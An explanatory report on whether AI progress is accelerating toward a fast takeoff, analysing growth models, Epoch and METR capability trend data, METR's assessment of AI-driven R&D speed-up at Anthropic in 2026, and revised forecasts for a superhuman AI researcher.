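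Growth can still be extremely fast even if each generation of AI takes time to train. Suppose each generation takes three months to build, the first doubles software efficiency, and each later one multiplies efficiency by the square of the previous factor. The four factors in the first year are 2, 4, 16 and 256, for a total gain of about 33,000-fold. Training time rules out the infinite growth in the equations, but not a takeoff within a year or two.

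Eth and Davidson suggest using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. Companies can also keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Neither approach can eliminate the delay from training. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusions stay the same when their simulation uses part of each software gain to speed up training.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Charles Jones, whose model underlies most of these analyses, doubts that automation will soon bring explosive growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of essential tasks. Output depends mainly on the slowest tasks, called weak links, even if machines do all the others almost instantly.

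In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. But if AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when AI takes over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary.

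*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same idea to AI research. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the best researchers in the field, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, or how much work AI does with a given amount of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

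When AI can do only some research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and how much they can do limits total output. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, AI that can do half of research tasks could raise output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute to run it. The maximum is about 370-fold at 90 percent of tasks and about 130,000-fold at 99 percent. An explosion could therefore happen before AI can do every task, but only if the share it can't do shrinks fast enough.

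Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each kind of progress, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion. The estimate for capability, based on the growth of METR's time horizon, is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the estimate for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, and that share rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore narrow the uncertainty more than any other data. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so 49 percent is probably too high for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

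Tadepalli agrees with Jones and Tonetti that unautomated tasks hold back growth. They differ mainly in how fast they expect AI to automate those tasks. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from decades of automation across whole industries, many of which involve physical work, while Tadepalli extrapolates from recent progress on software and research tasks. Research inside AI companies could therefore accelerate long before the wider economy does. But progress on tasks with clear measures of success may overstate AI's progress on research as a whole.

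Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would have doubled in less than eight months anyway. During the spurt, growth could look just like the start of a continuing acceleration.

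## Separating a jump from a faster trend in AI capability data

Test scores are the main evidence on whether AI progress has jumped, sped up once or begun to accelerate continuously. But only a handful of models a year set a new record, and each score has a sizeable margin of error, so for some time after a change, all three patterns can fit the data about equally well.

### Why the first few models settle little

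Suppose the best score on a test has been rising by 12 points a year and stands at 100 when something changes. A new model comes out every three months, and its measured score may be off by up to three points either way. The table compares the old trend with a six-point jump, a doubled slope, and a steepening curve. On the curve, the gain is four points in the first quarter and grows by two points every quarter after that.

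| Months after the change | Old trend | Six-point jump | Doubled slope | Steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 109 | 106 | 104 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 110 |
| 9 | 109 | 115 | 118 | 118 |
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 128 |
| 18 | 118 | 124 | 136 | 154 |
| 24 | 124 | 130 | 148 | 188 |

If the first three models score 107, 112 and 116, all three explanations remain possible, because none misses any score by more than three points. The jump and the doubled slope fit equally well, each matching one score exactly and missing the other two by one and two points. A year after the change, their predictions are six points apart, about the largest gap that measurement error could obscure. After 18 months, the predictions of all three explanations are at least 12 points apart, so one new model's score would be enough to choose between them.

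If each score may be off by up to E years' worth of progress, one new score is certain to separate a jump of D years from a rate k times the old one after

t = (D + 2E) / (k − 1)

In the example, D is half a year and E is a quarter of a year, so the wait is one year. If the slope had risen by only 20 percent, the wait would be five years. Averaging over several models shortens the wait.

A mixture fits the three scores better still. A jump of 2.7 points followed by a 50 percent steeper slope comes within half a point of each score. This is weak evidence for the mixture, because a line with adjustable height and slope can get close to many sets of three points. A more informative test is to fit a curve to the early models and see how well it predicts the later ones.

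A single model that scores far above the trend raises the same problem. Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, considers four explanations for such a score. If the score is a fluke, or the company used an unusually large amount of training compute, progress should soon return to its old pace. If AI has learned general skills for handling long tasks, or has made its developers much more productive, the fast progress should continue. Todd found the first two explanations more plausible, but the score is consistent with all four.

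### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested how well different curves predict the performance of later models, using four measures of AI capability. The first three were its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, and a combination of several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

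Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The rate is constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | The level, the rate or both can change |
| Straight line with at most one break | The rate can change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
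| Power law | The rate keeps rising, at a pace that depends on the exponent |
| Exponential | The rate's yearly increase itself grows |
| Hyperbola | The curve becomes vertical at a finite date |

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The time horizon was on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential curve on that scale means the time horizon grows much faster than exponentially.

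For its own index, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later scores. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch also repeated the comparison with single models or blocks of data left out, and counted any curve that won at least 5 percent of these trials as a joint winner. Because companies that release models more often can appear to be progressing faster, Epoch ran another version of the test with interpolated scores for the days between releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

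Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. In that fit, reasoning models had both a one-time jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep.

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, 19 months before Epoch's study. Over that time, a slope two to three times as steep would add 1.6 to 3.2 years of progress at the old rate. The jump would have to be worth at least that much to have contributed more than the steeper slope. The jump's exact size is hard to determine because the vertical gap between two lines with different slopes depends on the date of measurement.

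The cause is also uncertain. Over the same few months, companies began using more compute to answer each question and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Epoch's separate analysis of its index put the change in April 2024, five months before o1. With so few models, that date could easily be off by a few months, but some of the acceleration may have started before reasoning models.

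Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines. Over two or three years, a line with one bend and a gently steepening curve may differ by less than the error in the scores. A curve can also do well on a test that looks six months ahead mostly by having about the right slope now. The curves would differ much more over five years, but Epoch had no such data to test them on. The study is therefore good evidence that progress became faster, but much weaker evidence on whether it is still getting faster.

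*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon data, finds that four differently shaped curves fit the data equally well, though the choice of curve affects the forecast. The 95 percent interval for when the time horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic. The intervals overlap, but their earliest dates are almost three years apart.

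WeirdML V2 was the exception and showed no acceleration, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. WeirdML allows few attempts and no tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work, which could explain the difference. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

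### How METR's doubling time fell

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, it suggested that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but this estimate was based on only six models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress on this measure was thus about 50 percent faster in 2025 than the historical rate.

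METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, the doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone.

The essay predicted that the doubling time would return toward seven months in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning once it took up a sizable share of their budget. If the fast period lasted two years, time horizons would end up about ten times as long as on the old trend, a lead equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

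METR also estimates an 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully four times in five. One commenter on the essay thought this measure had stagnated after GPT-4, risen rapidly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. That would be a one-time jump, even though the 50 percent horizon of the same models looked more like a shift to a faster trend.

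By late 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's main trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a work week. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast in January was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A work week is about 40 hours, so the results for these later models favor the faster trend, although METR had by then changed its set of tasks.

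### Why longer tasks are hard to measure

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time could be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

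Identifying a jump requires trusting the scores of one or two models, and those scores have become less certain. In January 2026, METR cautioned that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were growing. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of progress even at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A jump worth half a year of progress could easily go unnoticed. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which had guessed rather than measured completion times.

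The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report, so METR had to build longer ones. This is expensive because METR typically had about four people attempt each task, which means about 160 hours of expert labor for a task that takes one work week. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, as they do with a 3.6-month doubling time, the labor needed to time a task at the frontier grows tenfold too.

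*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 20 update, adds longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

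Models are improving at this kind of work as well. On designing tests, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. But these grades are only a ranking, so nobody can tell from them how many years of past progress separate the two groups, or whether next year's improvement is larger than this year's. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish.

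### Scores without a natural unit

Numerical scores have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose AI scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a test in four successive years, so progress in points is steady. But if a model's usefulness grows with the square of its score, the yearly gains in usefulness are 300, 500 and 700, and progress is accelerating. If usefulness grows with the logarithm of the score, progress is slowing. AI capability has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim about acceleration needs such a scale.

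Epoch's combined mathematics index comes from a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability, based on which questions each system gets right. These estimates have no units, so Epoch set the scale to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models' scores.

A smooth change of scale preserves sudden jumps and sharp bends, including the ratio of slopes right at a bend, but it can straighten a gradual curve or make it bend the other way. Epoch's "two to three times" compares slopes over different ranges of scores, so it would change on another scale. Stating gains in years of past progress doesn't fully solve this, because extending the old trend still requires choosing a scale.

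Equal proportional increases in METR's time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI and compared this with how long they take people. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

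This could have made progress look faster than it was while the best models were passing through that range. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes, so a model that reached 15 minutes might have been only slightly better. The effect can't explain the fast growth since then, because the best models now have horizons far above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

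The choice of tasks affects the result even more. The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately tried to improve AI's performance in them. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Shorter horizons don't imply a different growth rate, but they make it risky to assume that a speed-up in programming extends to other work.

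### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checked the time horizons that people infer from benchmarks against figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the horizon inferred from Epoch's index for the companies' own models was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

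The best models available on September 1 had an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from Epoch's index into METR's units, which adds uncertainty beyond that in METR's own measurements.

The 12 minutes can be consistent with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which in September announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI can complete some tasks of that length long before it can complete four in five of them.

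OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, examines where its coding agents still perform unevenly. The agents finish 46 percent of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours. METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the model's 80 percent horizon, which Todd gives as one hour. The same ratio would put OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon at 10 to 15 minutes, so Naam's figure is plausible.

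Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it. This finding concerns the pace of research at one company and doesn't test whether the benchmark trend is correct.

Naam responds to three objections: that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The second objection is hard to settle because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

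Impossible tasks could greatly affect results at an 80 percent threshold. If 15 percent of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible, AI must complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, no AI can reach the threshold. METR's tasks are cleaner, and people had completed most of them. But real research includes badly specified tasks and dead ends, so excluding all of them would overstate how useful AI is.

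Whether the gap is growing matters more for takeoff speed than how large it is. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's recent pace, AI's performance on real research would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months but improve just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If so, AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

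Four months covers little more than one doubling, however, and OpenAI's researchers were changing which tasks they delegated. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Grouping the tasks by length corrects for only part of this change, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

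## The faster progress measured at Anthropic in 2026

Benchmarks may overstate how fast AI is improving at real research, but a company's scores over time can still show whether its progress has changed pace. Anthropic's scores rose unusually fast in 2026. First a single model seemed to jump, and then a series of models scored further and further above the old trend.

### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

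Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company tracks its models on AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes private benchmarks, so its scores differ from Epoch's. Before Mythos Preview, the best AECI score had risen almost linearly, by about 15.7 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6.

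At the old rate, eight points would have taken about six months. Only two months had passed, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of trend. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, and a year at that rate produces a lead of nearly eleven months. The faster rate matches the jump after

t = 4.1 / (1.9 − 1) ≈ 4.6 months

Suppose an ability was two years away on the old trend. The jump would shorten the wait to 20 months, and the faster rate would shorten it to less than 13 months.

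In April the data could not show which of the two had happened. Anthropic published two estimates of the new growth rate: 28.8 points a year (1.86 times the old rate) if growth changed at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 67.4 points a year (4.28 times the old rate) if it changed at Opus 4.6.

The figures differ so much because a lead of D months that builds up over T months implies a speed-up of

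1 + D / T

A lead of 4.1 months implies a 1.3-fold speed-up if it built up over a year, 1.9-fold if it built up over the 4.4 months since Opus 4.5, and about threefold if it built up over the two months since Opus 4.6. If it built up in one week, the speed-up is almost 19-fold. Anthropic's figure of 4.28 is higher than three partly because the eight-point gain is only approximate. Anthropic's steeper line rises by about 11 points in those two months. The later break also left only one model, Mythos Preview, to determine the new slope.

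Some evidence pointed to a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about where the old trend predicted. Mythos was also a new and larger family of models, and the gain from adding a larger size may come only once. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI, so the jump did not look like the start of a feedback loop. But Mythos Preview could not have sped up the work on Opus 4.7 in only nine days, and Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue the faster trend.

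### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The best evidence on what happened next comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most information about AI's capabilities and risks had come from the companies themselves. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

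Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR's team was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

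| Measure of progress | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent interval) |
| The same scores, with other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which leaves out much of the open-ended work on which AI is weaker.

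Even at the low end of the 95 percent interval, the faster pace would matter more than the Mythos jump. At 1.5 times the old pace, a year of progress produces a lead of six months, compared with four months from the jump. At 2.8 times, the lead is almost 22 months. However, the result depends more on METR's choice of method than on this interval. The lowest figure from the alternative analyses is 1.1 times the old pace, which adds only about five weeks in a year.

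METR offers two possible reasons the figure is lower when all developers are included. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which could make its recent growth look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, other companies' scores would be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of a 90 percent speed-up is 72 percent, so by this guess AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

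METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

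The AECI estimate is therefore only part of METR's case. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted too. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

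The hidden evidence might strengthen METR's conclusions, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher who favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. So the public can examine the 1.9 figure in some detail but has to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

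### A jump with no change of pace

The simplest alternative to METR's account is that Mythos Preview raised the level once and the growth rate never changed. Mowshowitz finds this defensible for the released models but says it fails once METR's chart includes Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic had estimated its own speed-up at about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models and got 1.9.

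Companies often have a model for weeks or months before they release it, so a chart with released models on the left and unreleased internal ones on the right will bend upward even if the pace of progress never changes. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's reanalysis of METR's data, found that two internal models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than released models with the same dates. At the new rate of about 29 points a year, that difference equals three weeks of progress, too little to explain a lead of eleven months.

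Comparing internal models only with one another avoids the problem. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer published more data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists the internal models' scores as 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November.

That is a gain of 10.5 points in about three months. The data include only the month for each model, so the true interval could be two to four months. Even over four months, the rate would be about 32 points a year, twice the old rate.

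Jumps alone would now explain the progress only if there was a second one in the autumn. That is possible, since the scores have some error and the November model also predicted text much better than its predecessors. But jumps every few months have the same effect on takeoff as a faster growth rate.

### A jump followed by a moderately faster trend

dprkay expected both a jump with Mythos Preview and moderately faster progress afterward, as Anthropic's staff began using the model. With a jump included and the smaller Sonnet models left out, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the old one. Because a new model needs time to affect research, dprkay also tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. It then rises to 1.69 times the old one.

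These fits attribute part of the lead to the jump, so a smaller rise in the growth rate is enough to explain the rest. They also account for the large gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. If better algorithms alone had made Mythos Preview so good, it is hard to see why Opus 4.7, which came out just afterward, was so much weaker. Anthropic may have used much less compute to train Opus 4.7, which would explain the difference.

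METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the overall acceleration. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Mythos Preview could be one of the exceptions, so more training compute could still have caused the jump.

The slope depends on which models the fit includes. Without the Mythos models, the line rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so one of the slopes must change. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's output. Growth from catching up would be temporary, but Opus 5.5 has already come close to the Mythos line, so catching up may be only part of the explanation.

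dprkay's own conclusion is that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before, but that for much of 2026 the figure was closer to 1.5. This would be continuing acceleration. Since steady growth in AECI corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon, a series of steeper and steeper lines would make time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

Anthropic's successive estimates slightly support this. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 documentation, about six weeks before METR's report, followed by the 1.7 and 1.9. If growth had doubled once and then stayed constant, we would not expect new models to keep raising the estimate. But METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all three numbers, and dprkay warns that the apparent pattern may be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

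Hiring could explain some of the faster progress. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring; one ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. In the standard model of research, steady growth in staff only maintains the old rate of progress, so hiring could speed up progress only if staff numbers began to grow faster.

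### Reasoning training that reached Anthropic a year late

A third explanation is that the growth rate rose once at each company, without feedback from AI. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, breaks down by company the 2024 acceleration that Epoch found in its index. In this breakdown, the acceleration came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend did not speed up in the same way until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. This later acceleration appears in both Epoch's public index and AECI.

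Few people attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing research, because AI agents were not good enough for that in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning took longer to have its full effect at Anthropic. Each company has doubled its own pace once, so the industry as a whole has not quadrupled its pace.

OpenAI's results fit this account well. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. 机器之心 reports that this loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to the reasoning models o1 and o3, while AECI scores rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. Later training must have produced nearly all of that gain.

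A late start on reinforcement learning fits Anthropic's own data less well and cannot fully explain its faster progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 had the same pretraining loss, yet the later model scored 10.5 points higher, a rate of almost exactly 15.7 points a year. So Anthropic was already getting large gains from training after pretraining well before its progress sped up, though it could still have greatly expanded reinforcement learning in late 2025.

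Pretraining improved as well. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, then to 0.225 for the internal model of November. Kaplan explains that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so reasoning training can't directly account for the lower loss. Reasoning training could still explain some of the gains in 2026, since the June model, Fable 5, had the same loss as Mythos Preview.

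METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is also relevant to nostalgebraist's account. Epoch AI dates the industry's first acceleration to April 2024, one month after METR's baseline begins, so METR's industry-wide figure compares recent progress with a period that was already fast. If figures from the two indexes can be multiplied, the frontier now moves about 1.9 × 1.4, or 2.7, times as fast as it did before April 2024.

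nostalgebraist can explain this without any company speeding up twice. Anthropic's slope was somewhat higher than OpenAI's before their respective breaks, and it was higher afterward too. When Anthropic took the lead, its steeper trend became the industry's. But takeoff speed depends on how fast the best AI improves, whichever company makes it, so by that measure there would have been two increases in the growth rate.

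### What the rival explanations predict

METR's access ended in October, so Anthropic's November model provides a small test. Two months after the September model, the score would be 184.4 at the old rate, 186.1 at dprkay's 1.63 times that rate, and 186.8 at METR's 1.9 times. The November model scored 186.3. This is only weak evidence for a faster rate, because the old rate would have given 185.7 if the two models were three months apart.

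The possibilities are easier to tell apart in longer forecasts. The table starts from the November model and uses 15.7 points a year as the old rate. In the last row, growth starts at 1.9 times that rate and doubles over the following year.

| Growth after November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the old rate | 194 | 202 |
| 1.63 times the old rate | 199 | 212 |
| 1.9 times the old rate | 201 | 216 |
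| Continuing acceleration | 204 | 229 |

If each score can be off by up to three points, one model's score in November 2027 would be enough to clearly tell the old rate from any of the faster ones, and continuing acceleration from a constant rate. It would not be enough to tell 1.63 from 1.9, which would take nearly a year and a half and make little difference to takeoff. The disagreement about the cause is more important.

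If AI is now causing most of the extra speed, better models should speed up research further. If reasoning training is causing it, growth should settle at its new rate and may later slow down. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute. dprkay thinks this share may now be too high to double again.

Anthropic's faster progress may be temporary, as OpenAI's appears to have been. OpenAI's released models gained 22 AECI points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 points a year. They gained another 27.4 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 a year. This looks more like a burst from the switch to reasoning than a lasting rise in the growth rate. However, the comparison uses only three models, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public settings but its own models in their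 best internal settings.

Other companies' progress can also help test whether AI caused the speedup. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a lot too. In OpenAI's data, researchers use about ten times as many tokens as in July and change far more lines of code, but each runs hardly any more experiments. Grendel1209 sees this as evidence against METR's conclusions, but compute may instead be limiting the number of experiments, or researchers may be choosing better ones.

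*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because the rate at which their scores on the capabilities index rise has not increased by anything like that factor. But the change is hard to attribute to reasoning training, and it began while AI was taking on more of the research.

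Even if reasoning training caused much of the speed-up, a feedback loop could still follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI labor caused the faster progress, the first step is stronger than Davidson had thought. If reinforcement learning made progress easier, the third step is stronger. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of the strength of at least one step.

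Davidson regards the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that, and he doesn't consider an intelligence explosion inevitable. Progress nearly doubled without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labor achieves almost nothing unless compute keeps up. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may work only at larger scales.

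### What the new rate does to forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and includes Daniel Kokotajlo, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) mainly forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

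Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. The group had also used a model to estimate how much AI would speed up research. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The group now takes METR's report to imply a speedup of that size by that date, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

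All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

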